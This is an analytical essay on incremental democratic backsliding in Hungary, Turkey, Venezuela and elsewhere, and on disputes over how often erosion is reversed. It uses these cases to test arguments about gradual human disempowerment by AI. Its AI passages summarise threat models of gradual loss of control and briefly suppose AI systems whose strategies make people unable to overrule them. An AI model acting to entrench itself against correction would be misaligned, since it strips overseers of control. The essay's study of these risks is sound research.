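# Incremental democratic backsliding as a precedent for gradual erosion that goes uncorrected

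## What is democratic backsliding, and why compare it with losing control to AI?

Democratic backsliding, or democratic erosion, is the weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. It usually happens in small steps, most of them legal. A governing party might change how judges are appointed, then rewrite the rules for broadcasters, and a year or two later replace members of the electoral commission. Political scientists speak of breakdown only when a country no longer meets the minimum standard for democracy, in practice free and fair elections. A democracy can erode for years without breaking down, and some countries reverse the decline. Lührmann and Lindberg (2019), in *A New Way of Measuring Shifts Toward Autocracy*, counted seventy-five episodes of substantial democratic decline since 1994.

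Some AI researchers worry that people could lose control in a similar way, by gradually handing the running of firms, public offices and cultural life to AI systems until nobody could take it back. Others answer that people can correct such a loss because it is slow. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how societies respond to gradual harm. Democratic erosion offers evidence on the second question because it has happened in dozens of countries over several decades.

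### How erosion took over from the coup

Democracies used to fall more abruptly. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) compared six ways of attacking a democracy and found that the three most blatant had become rarer since the Cold War. The chance that a democracy would suffer a successful coup dropped almost to zero in the early 2000s. Executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes full power all at once, also became rarer. Bermeo lists five in the 1990s, from Peru in 1992 to Haiti in 1999, and only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Crude fraud on polling day declined too. Bermeo quotes a diplomat as saying, "Today, only amateurs steal elections on election-day." The coup figures end in 2014, before the series of military takeovers in the Sahel that began in 2020, so the decline in coups now looks less final.

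Two slower methods became more common as the blatant ones declined. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader uses referendums, parliamentary votes or lawful decrees to weaken, one by one, the bodies that can limit the leader's power. The leader can therefore claim a democratic mandate for each change. In Ecuador in 2007, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal to elect a constitutional assembly. The assembly sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of legislative seats, more than the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. In December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

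The other method is the strategic manipulation of elections. Here the incumbent, the leader or party in office, tilts the contest long before polling day: by keeping rivals off the ballot, packing the electoral commission, spending public money on the campaign or harassing opponents. Observers who arrive to watch the count may find little to object to. (Bermeo's sixth form, the "promissory" coup, in which the plotters pledge an early return to elections, has also persisted. It is sudden, however, and has little bearing on gradual loss.)

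Bermeo explains the shift by incentives. Donors had begun to cut aid to governments that came to power by coup, and election monitors had made open fraud riskier. These defences worked against the coups and open fraud they were designed to stop, so ambitious leaders turned to methods that triggered neither response.

### Horizontal and vertical checks

Aggrandizement removes limits on the executive, and political scientists group these limits by source. Horizontal checks come from other institutions, as when a constitutional court strikes down an unlawful decree. Vertical checks come from citizens, who can vote a government out, protest, or refuse to cooperate.

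Elections can continue while a government takes more control of the courts, as they did in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. His government won a referendum in 2010 on about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

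That order of events is common. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, tracked 31 indicators of government accountability across 69 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Horizontal checks tended to decay first, followed by the media and civil society, which the paper treats as a separate category, and then vertical checks. Citizens therefore usually keep the vote for some time after courts and parliaments have weakened, even if elections already favour the incumbent.

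### Gradual disempowerment, and the reply that there is time

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk is about something closer to a coup, in which a system or a small group seizes control quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even an autocrat has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI systems come to do most of that work, people lose their implicit control, which also weakens their explicit control. This can happen without any AI scheming, because firms and governments hand decisions to AI to avoid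 falling behind competitors that do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice a gradual loss of control to AI and organise to stop it, mainly because pressure in one domain spills into the others. For example, people who wanted to protect human jobs might turn to the state, but the companies that profit from replacing workers would by then have more money to influence both the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could disable the usual means of correcting course and end in an effectively irreversible loss of influence. Their argument is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole sequence. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, takes the problem seriously in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* but is very uncertain how likely it is.

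Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) states the reply most plainly. In a sudden AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, people may not see the danger until it is too late, and powerful opponents will be working to defeat any resistance. If control is lost gradually, people will understand the problem much better once it is under way, can respond more effectively than they could today, and may have capable AI to help them. The more everyone stands to lose, the stronger their incentive to act. Davidson concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait. Davidson calls the piece rough notes, and it also describes a scenario in which the reply fails. In that scenario, anyone who wants to can see what is happening, but others deny it or deny that it is bad, and the hundreds of officials and company leaders who would have to act together never manage to. Davidson finds this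 scenario coherent but rather unlikely.

Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds them back. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies argue, mobilise and sometimes reverse course. The criticism is fair, but it does not settle whether the opposition would win. In Turkey, for example, the mass removal of judges came the year after the large 2013 protests around Istanbul's Gezi Park.

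### What the democratic record can test

The reply from time contains several claims: AI-driven change will be slow, people will be able to see it and will mind, they will still have the means to do something about it, and they will use those means. The history of democracies is evidence about the last claim, which is whether people who value something, have the legal power to defend it and have years to act actually defend it. It is not evidence about the speed of AI progress or the usefulness of AI advisers.

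Erosion often supplies those conditions. Erdoğan's party took office after the election of 2002, twelve years before the purge of the courts, and voters could have removed it in 2007 or 2011. They gave it a larger share of the vote each time. But the test is hard to apply here, because those voters may have failed to defend something they valued or may have approved of what they saw. Bermeo observes that aggrandizement occurs where a majority in its favour is already forming, and that some of the Turkish measures curbed military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials. A case counts against the reply only to the extent that the people who did not resist cared about what they were losing, and we cannot establish that from election results alone.

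In most other respects, conditions in a democracy favour correction. It has courts and scheduled elections, and its citizens can learn from other countries. If correction often fails even there, then time to act is not enough by itself. Successful correction would be harder to generalise to AI, because voting, striking and refusing orders have force in a state that needs its people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. However, an eroding democracy also has a leader who makes correction harder by working to divide and disable the opposition, while gradual disempowerment requires no such person.

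"Correction" also covers noticing a harmful trend, stopping it, and repairing the damage, and a society can do one of these without the next.

Backsliding is hard to notice, even for specialists. Changes to district boundaries or voter registration are dull, and democracies often make them for ordinary reasons. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, propose counting a case as backsliding only if it degrades at least two of three things: competition in elections, participation by citizens, and the accountability of officials. They also report a comparison of five datasets that can register such declines. One recorded movement towards autocracy in about 2.5 percent of its cases and another in more than 11 percent. The datasets' measures of how democratic a country was correlated at about 0.85, but their measures of whether it was changing correlated at only 0.33. Part of the disagreement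 arises because the datasets use different concepts of democracy, but a citizen trying to judge a new electoral law has the same problem with less information.

Stopping gradual erosion takes power and coordination as well as awareness. At the end of 2015, Bermeo pointed to two hopeful cases, Ecuador and Venezuela. In Ecuador, after mass protests and local election defeats, Correa had announced that he would not stand again. He left office, and voters restored term limits in 2018. Venezuela's opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, but the supreme court sided with the government, annulled much of what the new assembly did, and briefly took over its powers in 2017. The opposition had noticed the danger and won an election, but it still could not stop the government. 80,000 Hours imagines a similar problem in a company. The directors understand their position, but when they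 try to overrule the company's AI systems, the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy.

Repair comes last and can take longest. Hungary's voters removed the best-known backsliding government in April 2026, but that did not by itself undo the rules and appointments it left behind. Repair is the stage that matters most for the AI hypothesis, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A society that noticed late and failed to stop the loss, but could still reverse it a generation later, would have suffered badly without meeting that definition. For states, Bermeo's data are somewhat encouraging, because countries whose democracies collapsed in recent decades spent less time under autocracy than those whose democracies collapsed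 earlier in the post-war period.

A precedent can show that a kind of failure is possible, and close study can show what caused it, but a precedent cannot by itself give the probability of a similar failure with AI. If half of all eroding democracies had recovered, for example, that rate would reflect the countries' wealth, the skill of particular leaders, pressure from abroad and luck. There is no reason to expect the same mixture where ministries and firms run on AI. Jedlička, who draws on the history of weapons and of the internet, treats such analogies mainly as a way to find recurring patterns, without assuming that AI will repeat them.

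The reasons that resistance to backsliding failed apply to AI better than the frequency of failure does, and each reason has to be examined separately. If resistance failed in some country because the decisive changes were too technical for the public to follow, the same could easily happen when a tax authority lets an AI system settle its disputes. If it failed because voters preferred the leader's party to any alternative, the parallel is much weaker, since the AI system has no party and does not stand for election.

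## How does an elected leader dismantle checks step by step?

Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the clearest case. Most of the steps his party, Fidesz, took between 2010 and 2025 were formally lawful, came with an official reason and resembled something another democracy already did. Fidesz made most of the changes in the first three years of that period, so the order is easy to follow.

### Hungary in 2010: a large majority and its first uses

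In April 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote. Voters were punishing the Socialists for corruption and a collapsing economy, and the electoral system magnified the result. At the time, 258 votes in parliament's single chamber were enough to change any part of the constitution without a referendum. *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth 2011) explains that this left the Constitutional Court as the only serious check on a two-thirds majority.

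A coalition of Socialists and liberals that held two-thirds of the seats from 1994 to 1998 had used the same power with more restraint. It added a rule that four-fifths of members must agree on how to prepare a new constitution. Fidesz repealed that rule in July 2010 by a two-thirds vote. The political theorist Andrew Arato objected that a two-thirds majority could not repeal a four-fifths requirement, but the constitution did not exempt any of its provisions from amendment.

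That summer Fidesz also changed how parliament chose constitutional judges. Until then each parliamentary party had one seat on the committee that nominated them, so a large party needed help from its rivals. On the new committee, parties had seats in proportion to their strength, as they do on most parliamentary committees. Parliament still had to elect each judge by a two-thirds majority, as in Germany, where parties have to bargain because none of them holds two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz held two-thirds, so it could now nominate and elect judges alone. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *New Rules on the Constitutional Court* (2012), a fact sheet from a human rights group, concluded that this combination of rules did not guarantee the judges' independence.

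Fidesz rewrote the media laws in the same year. It merged the telecommunications and broadcasting regulators into one authority. The prime minister appointed its head for nine years, more than two parliamentary terms. A Media Council within the authority awarded radio frequencies and could fine outlets over their content. Parliament elected the council's five members, also for nine years, and all of the first five were Fidesz nominees. Officials answered critics by citing 56 regulations from 20 European states as precedents. Brouillette and van Beek's *Hungarian media laws in Europe* collected expert analyses of all 56 and found Hungary's laws largely inconsistent with them. Fidesz had some reason to suspect the study of partisanship, because the Center for Media and Communication Studies in Budapest published it with money from the Open Society Foundations, the network of Orbán's opponent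 George Soros. But anyone can check the study's findings against the cited regulations.

The first open clash with the Constitutional Court came in October 2010, when the judges struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments in the public sector. Three weeks later, on 16 November, parliament took away most of the court's power over budget and tax laws. The Centre for Eastern Studies' *Hungary* (2010), published the next day, described the change as part of an effort to secure a monopoly of authority for the political right.

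The official reason was the state of the public finances, and the restriction later applied for as long as public debt exceeded half of GDP. The court could annul such laws only to protect a short list of rights, among them human dignity and freedom of religion. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, accepted the debt limit as a legitimate aim. But its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) objected that the government could now pursue that aim through unconstitutional laws, and it expected debt to stay above the threshold for the foreseeable future. The judges got around the restriction once, in May 2011, when they relied on human dignity to rule against a new version of the 98 percent tax, which applied retroactively to the previous five years.

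### The 2011 constitution and the laws around it

Fidesz had a respectable reason to write a new constitution, since Hungary was the only country in the region that had not adopted an entirely new one after communism, and the existing text was explicitly temporary. Members of the governing parties tabled a draft on 14 March 2011, and parliament adopted it on 18 April with only their votes. The opposition had already left the drafting process, mainly because of the November restriction on the court. Orbán still claimed popular approval. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (Halmai, 2018) quotes him telling European critics that the government had put questions to the people, and that more than 80 percent had wanted a constitution that balanced individual freedom against the interests of the community.

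The new constitution refers more than fifty times to "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. France, Austria and Croatia also have such laws, and the requirement normally encourages wide agreement. Fidesz had the votes to meet it in 2011, but a later government with only an ordinary majority could not change the basic rules on taxes, pensions or the media regulator. The Venice Commission warned that the more policy a parliament puts beyond a simple majority, "the less significance will future elections have".

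Hungary's parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen in 2011, which gave Fidesz four extra seats to fill, and lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve. It also let individuals challenge court judgments that violated their rights, as well as the laws behind those judgments, much as Germans can. The new judges seemed to be there to handle the additional complaints, although many of these would be politically minor. Turkey had also enlarged its court and widened the right to complain a year earlier. According to Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), critics in both countries could not tell whether the government was packing the court or helping it handle more cases.

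Hungary had also allowed anyone to challenge any law before the court, even if it did not affect them. In February 2011 the government asked the Venice Commission whether it could abolish this right, noting that the court received about 1,600 such petitions a year. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Three Legal Questions* (2011) answered that most European countries had no such right, and that Hungary could remove it without breaking any European standard if it introduced a full individual complaint. The Commission nevertheless advised keeping some limited form of the right.

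The right ended on 1 January 2012, and pending petitions lapsed with it. The HCLU's *NGO analysis of the new Constitutional Court Act of Hungary* (2012), a critique by civil liberties groups, called this unconstitutional. From then on, only the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament could challenge a law in the abstract. The Socialists and greens together held less than a quarter of the seats, so they needed the support of the far-right party Jobbik to bring a challenge. The reform was ordinary by European standards, but it left the opposition with almost no way to bring Fidesz's laws before the court.

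Hungary's constitution lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, the general retirement age. Fidesz said that the older judges' training was out of date. The Venice Commission reported estimates that about 300 of the most experienced judges would have to leave within a year. Because judges rose to court presidencies through long careers, nearly half of the presidencies in the lower courts became vacant. The head of a new National Judicial Office could fill many of these posts and could also move cases between courts, officially to reduce backlogs. In 2012 the Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both ruled against the early retirements. *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (Scheppele, 2013) points out that Hungary complied by taking the judges back, but not into their old leadership posts. In 2013 Hungary gave up the power to move cases, but the new court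 presidents were already in place.

In December 2011 parliament passed a new electoral law. It cut the number of seats from 386 to 199, a popular saving, and redrew the districts, whose unequal populations the Constitutional Court had criticised years before. It also replaced two rounds of voting with one, as in Britain. Opposition parties could therefore no longer compete in the first round and unite behind the strongest candidate in the second. Another rule credited a party's national list with votes that its winning candidates had not needed. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 percent of the list vote and kept two-thirds of the seats. (Rules like these reward whichever party is largest. The party that finally beat Orbán in April 2026 took 71 percent of the seats, as Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) notes.)

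The Constitutional Court kept annulling laws while older judges still held a majority. Fidesz dropped its plan for compulsory voter registration after the court ruled against it. In March 2013, however, it passed a fourth amendment to the new constitution that included several rules the court had rejected. Defenders compared this with France, which had amended its constitution after its constitutional council rejected gender quotas.

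The amendment also repealed the court's decisions from before 2012, while leaving their "legal effects" intact. *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) explains that laws the court had already annulled stayed annulled, but its reasoning over two decades lost its authority. By that spring, three years after the election, Fidesz had chosen most of the judges. The legal scholar Zoltán Szente analysed the court's decisions from 2010 to 2014 and found that judges voted more or less consistently with the political side that had nominated them.

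Fidesz also filled offices that could obstruct a later government. It lengthened the chief prosecutor's term from six years to nine and raised the majority needed to elect one to two-thirds. It said these changes would strengthen the office's independence. If a future parliament could not reach two-thirds for a successor, the incumbent would stay. A new Budget Council could veto any budget that added to the debt, with no deadline for doing so, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March. Scheppele argued that these two rules together could bring down a non-Fidesz government in its first year. No such government took office until 2026, so the argument went untested for fourteen years. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele observed in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012) that Fidesz had freed itself from most constraints while giving its loyalists vetoes over its successors.

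### The press and foreign money, 2018 to 2025

Later steps mostly targeted the media and civil society, which could still tell voters what the government was doing. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets donated them to a single foundation. Several of these owners were businessmen who had prospered under Fidesz. Supporters described the foundation as a conservative counterweight to a liberal press. A week later the government declared the merger of strategic national importance, which exempted it from review under the competition law. German law also lets the economics minister approve a merger in the public interest, but only after the competition authority has examined and blocked it.

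By this time the earlier changes were reinforcing one another. In 2017 the Media Council's objection stopped the broadcaster RTL from buying the publisher of a large independent news site, yet the council never examined the much bigger merger. The Constitutional Court, whose judges had all taken office since 2010, upheld the exemption in 2020. *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the Digital Era* (Bleyer-Simon, Polyak and Urban, 2024) put the risk to market plurality in Hungary's media at 83 percent for 2023 and the risk to political independence at 80 percent, both in the high range.

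In December 2023 parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign attempts to influence Hungarian politics. The concern had a basis in fact, because money from an American organisation had reached the opposition's campaign in 2022. Officials cited the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. The Hungarian office had a wider remit. It could investigate any organisation whose foreign-funded work might influence voters, demand its documents and publish findings that the organisation could not appeal. It could not impose fines, but pro-government media could spread its accusations. Its early targets included the Hungarian branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó. A bill introduced in May 2025 would have let the government restrict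 the funding of organisations the office named. Fidesz postponed the vote in June after large protests.

### Autocratic legalism and the "Frankenstate"

The sociologist and legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has given this method its two best-known names. One is autocratic legalism, a term that de Sa e Silva traces to Javier Corrales's work on Venezuela. Corrales applied it to a government that uses the law, abuses it and declines to enforce it as suits its purposes. Scheppele focuses on elected leaders who follow the correct procedure to make new laws that remove the limits on their own power.

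A law can be judged by two standards. It meets the formal standard if parliament followed the rules when passing it, and the constitutional standard only if its content also respects rights and the limits on power. A court can usually annul a law that meets only the formal standard. But a party that can rewrite the constitution and choose the judges can decide what the constitutional standard requires.

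Scheppele also calls the result a "Frankenstate" because, like Frankenstein's monster, it combines normal parts from different bodies: "No one part is objectionable; the horror emerges from the combinations." An observer who checks separately for elections, courts and an ombudsman will find them all and pass the country. *Autocratic Legalism* gives an example from electoral law. American states draw district boundaries for partisan advantage, but they must keep districts nearly equal in population, and each state draws only its own. Germany lets districts differ from the average size by up to 15 percent, but it distributes seats in proportion to the national vote, so the differences have little effect on the result. A government that combines American boundary-drawing with German tolerance for unequal districts, but omits the safeguards of both systems, can win elections it would otherwise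 lose.

Béla Pokol, a legal scholar and defender of Orbán whom the Fidesz majority later elected to the Constitutional Court, likened the new system to Britain's, where the winner of an election governs with few formal limits. Halmai replies that Britain restrains its governments by custom, and since 1998 increasingly through the courts, while Hungary kept a constitutional court but took away its power. If custom alone is the test, this reply seems to me only partly right, because custom is hard to measure. Hungary's locked-in laws are a firmer difference between the two systems.

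A Hungarian government needed a two-thirds majority in parliament to undo what Fidesz had done, whereas a British government with a majority of one can repeal any law its predecessor passed.

Even in Hungary, some of the changes were objectionable on their own. The Venice Commission accepted the end of public petitions, but it criticised the budget restriction, the retirement age and the number of cardinal laws individually and within months. It also said that the changes to the court's membership had to be assessed together with the cuts to its powers. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, later concluded that the new framework as a whole had concentrated power excessively and weakened oversight, but in 2013 the full assembly declined to place Hungary under formal monitoring.

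Specialists therefore noticed early, but ordinary Hungarians had a harder time, partly because of how the government reported the criticism. The Commission's opinion on the constitution had no official Hungarian translation, and HCLU's *NGOs analyze Government reactions concerning the Venice Commission's opinion* accused governing politicians of misleading the public about its content.

### Turkey, Venezuela and erosion without a strong leader

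Hungary followed the most common route to backsliding that Riedl, McCoy and colleagues identify across fifteen countries in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*. In this route, which they call legislative capture, a leader with a disciplined party uses parliament to weaken the other checks on power. Leaders who lack the necessary seats may bypass parliament by appealing directly to voters, or seize powers by decree.

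In 2010, Turkey's governing party lacked the two-thirds majority in parliament it needed to amend the constitution by itself, but it had the three-fifths needed to put amendments to a referendum. It put 26 of them to voters as a single package on the thirtieth anniversary of the 1980 coup. Many were popular or overdue. They protected personal data, allowed special measures for women and children, gave public employees collective bargaining, created an ombudsman and ended the immunity of the generals behind the coup.

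The same package added six regular seats to the Constitutional Court, where the president would now choose most of the judges, and expanded the board that appoints and disciplines judges from seven members to twenty-two. The government could defend both changes by pointing to Europe, where broader judicial boards and a right of individual complaint to the constitutional court are common. The European Commission welcomed the package as a step in the right direction. Voters could not approve the new rights without also approving the changes to the courts, and the government's opponents split over what to do. The package passed with 58 percent of the vote. Riedl and colleagues describe the same technique in ordinary legislation, where omnibus bills mix harmless or useful changes with damaging ones.

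Hugo Chávez started from a weaker position in Venezuela. He won the presidency in December 1998 from outside the two main parties, and his opponents controlled Congress. The constitution had no procedure for a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a new constitution, but Colombia had convened one in 1990 with its supreme court's approval. Venezuela's supreme court likewise allowed Chávez to ask voters whether to convene an assembly, and they agreed in April 1999. The rules for electing the assembly then gave his supporters 95 percent of the seats on 60 percent of the vote, according to *Autocratic Legalism*.

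Besides drafting a constitution, the assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary, dismissed judges and curtailed the elected Congress. The constitution that voters approved in December abolished the senate, which had been an important limit on the president, and lengthened the presidential term. It also added rights, which made the constitution harder to oppose. This took about a year, much less time than Erdoğan needed. Ecuador's Rafael Correa later copied the method.

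Some erosion has no dominant leader. Riedl and colleagues use the term elite collusion for cases where rival politicians and their wealthy backers take turns in office and protect one another from voters and courts. Peru has had a series of weak presidents, and parties in its Congress have extended their influence over the judiciary. In 2024 they voted to remove two members of the board that appoints judges. Opponents cannot end this kind of erosion by defeating one person at the polls, because that person's replacement may be part of the same arrangement.

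## How often is democratic erosion stopped or reversed?

Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela are well known because erosion went so far there, so researchers have estimated how often countries stop it by counting cases across the world. Their headline results seem to conflict. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) found that only about one democracy in five avoided breakdown once a substantial decline had begun. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 70 percent of declines in the last thirty years turned round. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argued in reply that almost none of the recoveries since 1994 had lasted. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) found that four of 25 backsliding countries had regained their original level of democracy, and only one had held it for more than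 five years.

All four teams use the same data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project in which thousands of experts score countries each year. The results differ mainly because the teams count different things.

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | Declines that began in a democracy, 1900–2019 | The decline ends without breakdown | 19 of 84 finished declines |
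| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues | Declines in any country, including autocracies, 1900–2022 | A substantial rise begins within five years of the decline's end | 98 turnarounds, or 48 percent of declines |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 | The score then falls by no more than 0.05 in five years | 2 countries |
| Somer and McCoy | Gradual declines, 1990–2024 | The country regains its original score | 4 of 25, one of them for over five years |

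### Why the counts seem to disagree

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections and the freedoms they need, such as free speech. Boese and colleagues record a decline when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in one year and by at least 0.10 in total. The decline ends if the score stops falling for several years or clearly recovers. They record a breakdown at once if the country stops holding multiparty elections. Otherwise, they wait until the country has held an election as an autocracy or has been an autocracy for five years.

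By this method, 59 declines began in democracies between 1993 and 2019. Of the 47 that had finished, 36 ended in breakdown, and democracy survived the other 11, or 23 percent. The survival rate before 1993 was about the same, at 22 percent. But declines have become more common, with more than two starting a year since 1993, compared with fewer than one every two years before that.

These figures include coups. Mali, for example, counts as a breakdown because soldiers overthrew its government in 2012. The one-in-five rate therefore combines gradual erosion with sudden seizures of power, and it does not measure how democracies fare when an elected leader erodes them slowly enough to leave years to respond.

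Unresolved cases add more uncertainty. Nord and Lindberg (2025), in a V-Dem policy brief, extended the count to 2023 and found 64 declines since 1994. Democracy had broken down in 40 of the 49 with a known outcome. The survival rate would be 14 percent if democracy eventually broke down in all 15 unresolved cases, and 38 percent if it survived in all of them.

Nord and Lindberg report that democracy returned after 54 percent of the breakdowns since 1994, through what they call a U-turn, a decline followed closely by a recovery. Including the nine countries that never broke down, democracy survived or returned in about thirty of the 49 cases. (The total is approximate because some of the brief's percentages do not match its counts.) So although most declining democracies break down, most are democracies some years later.

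In the larger U-turn study, 44 of the 98 turnarounds began in democracies, and democracy broke down before recovering in 39 of those. Almost all of the 44 became democracies again, and the average turnaround came about five years after the decline began. These fairly quick recoveries are encouraging for the AI case only if people could also recover after losing control, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

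Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues also report that 93 percent of turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. But more than half began in autocracies, where restoring the earlier level may only mean returning to a milder autocracy. Bianchi and colleagues found that 36 of the 68 turnarounds that ended near their starting level began and ended outside democracy.

They also found that about 82 percent of recoveries to democracy before 1994 lasted at least five years. Since then, only those in Mali and Malawi have lasted that long, and both countries ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

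This test is demanding because a country fails it by losing more than 0.05 points within five years, half the loss that would count as a new decline. A country can therefore fail while remaining a democracy. Five of the 21 recoveries since 1994 also ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it is too early to tell whether they lasted. Of the other 16, two lasted, which is still very few. (The article gives 10.5 percent, which does not quite match its own totals.) The contrast with earlier decades is harder to interpret because the earlier turnarounds include cases such as the Netherlands after the German occupation, where restoring democracy meant removing a foreign army rather than repairing courts that an elected government had filled with loyalists.

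Somer and McCoy come closest to measuring the kind of erosion that happened in Hungary. They require at least five years of continuous decline and exclude any year in which the score fell by more than 0.084, the average fall after a coup. They use V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive to the electoral measure. Recovery is harder by this standard because a country has to restore its courts and parliament as well as its elections.

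The paper found only one lasting recovery in 25 partly because many cases were still unresolved. Three of the four recovered countries, Czechia, Guatemala and Poland, had not yet had time to reach five years, and another six had only recently begun to improve. Nine were still eroding, including Hungary, whose voters removed Orbán in the month the paper appeared. The remaining six, including Bolivia, Moldova and Serbia, are more worrying because democracy there began to recover and then eroded again.

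The one lasting recovery was in Sri Lanka, and it depended heavily on a low starting point. The country's score was only 0.341 when its decline began in 2002, so a full recovery meant returning to roughly Hungary's 2024 level (0.318). Bianchi and colleagues, however, cite Sri Lanka as an example of failed repair, because loyalists of the former president obstructed reform after 2015 and his brother won the presidency in 2019. The choice of starting point also matters for Poland. Somer and McCoy measure its recovery against its 2016 score, but the decline had begun in 2015, when the Law and Justice party won power. V-Dem's newest data still put Poland below its 2015 level.

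### Attempts that never enter the lists

These counts make correction look rarer than it is because they mostly include attempts that were not stopped early. If a leader tries to pack a court and loses the vote in parliament, for example, the country's score may never change by 0.10, and then none of the counts include the attempt.

Of the 49 finished declines since 1994, nine ended without democratic breakdown, or 18 percent. This rate leaves out attempts that opponents blocked early, and nobody knows how many there were. If there were another 49, democracy would have survived 58 of 98 attempts, or 59 percent.

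Countries with no recorded decline give some idea of what the lists omit. Nord and Lindberg found that 54 percent of democracies had gone through no episode of backsliding since 1994. That figure isn't a success rate either, because it includes countries such as Switzerland, where perhaps nobody made a serious attempt to erode democracy.

We also can't assume that the unlisted countries would fare as badly as the listed ones if erosion began there. Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but that wealth made no clear difference to whether they survived a decline once it had begun. Democracies with strong courts and long experience of democracy were both less likely to start declining and more likely to survive if they did. These are correlations, but they suggest that preventing erosion and stopping it are partly different problems. For gradual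 loss of control, the conditional rate is therefore useful for judging the prospects of a society that has already let the process run for some time, but much less so for one that objects to the first step.

### Do experts exaggerate the decline?

Most of V-Dem's indicators are expert judgements, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media. Typically, five or more specialists on a country rate each indicator. If these specialists have become more pessimistic over the years, some of the recorded erosion did not happen.

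In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked at indicators that need less judgement than expert ratings, such as how well incumbents do in elections and how many journalists are killed. They found little evidence that the world as a whole had become less democratic over the previous decade. They considered two explanations for why expert ratings showed a decline that these indicators did not. Constant talk of a democratic crisis may have influenced the experts, many of whom live in the United States, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng could not rule out that democracy was declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify that claim.

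The Hungarian case gives some support to the second explanation, that objective indicators miss subtle erosion. A count of murdered journalists, for example, would not register a new procedure for nominating constitutional judges. But if governments around the world were successfully tilting elections, incumbents should in time lose less often, and Little and Meng did not find that. The explanation also makes the claim of decline hard to refute, because any objective indicator that stays flat could be dismissed as missing subtle changes.

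The organisations that produce the ratings defended them. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House, an American organisation whose ratings had shown global decline for seventeen years in a row. Its ratings cover civil liberties as well as electoral competition, and most of its analysts are based outside the United States, which weakens the idea of an American echo chamber. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues objected to gaps in Little and Meng's data and to using their index to judge individual countries. Both replies come from people with a stake in the ratings, but the objections about coverage hold regardless.

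A third group, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* used observable facts to predict the scores of three established indices, including V-Dem and Freedom House. The predicted scores showed backsliding, but it began later and was milder than in some of the original indices. The average level of democracy had stayed flat or, at most, declined modestly. Freedom House's scores fit the observable facts least well. Two of the four researchers had also signed V-Dem's reply, so they had no obvious motive to play down the decline. Their result lies between those of the two camps and seems the best estimate of the global trend up to that point.

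Scoring by language models has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) tested two leading models of the time on V-Dem's indicators. The models mostly agreed with the experts, but where they disagreed, some were consistently too pessimistic and others too generous. Agreement would be only weak support for the experts' scores, because models learn from the same public discussion that may have influenced the experts. Another option, described in Democratic Erosion's 2025 guide to the available measures, is to record individual events such as crackdowns or protests. These records show in detail how erosion and resistance unfold, but they are hard to combine into a comparison between countries.

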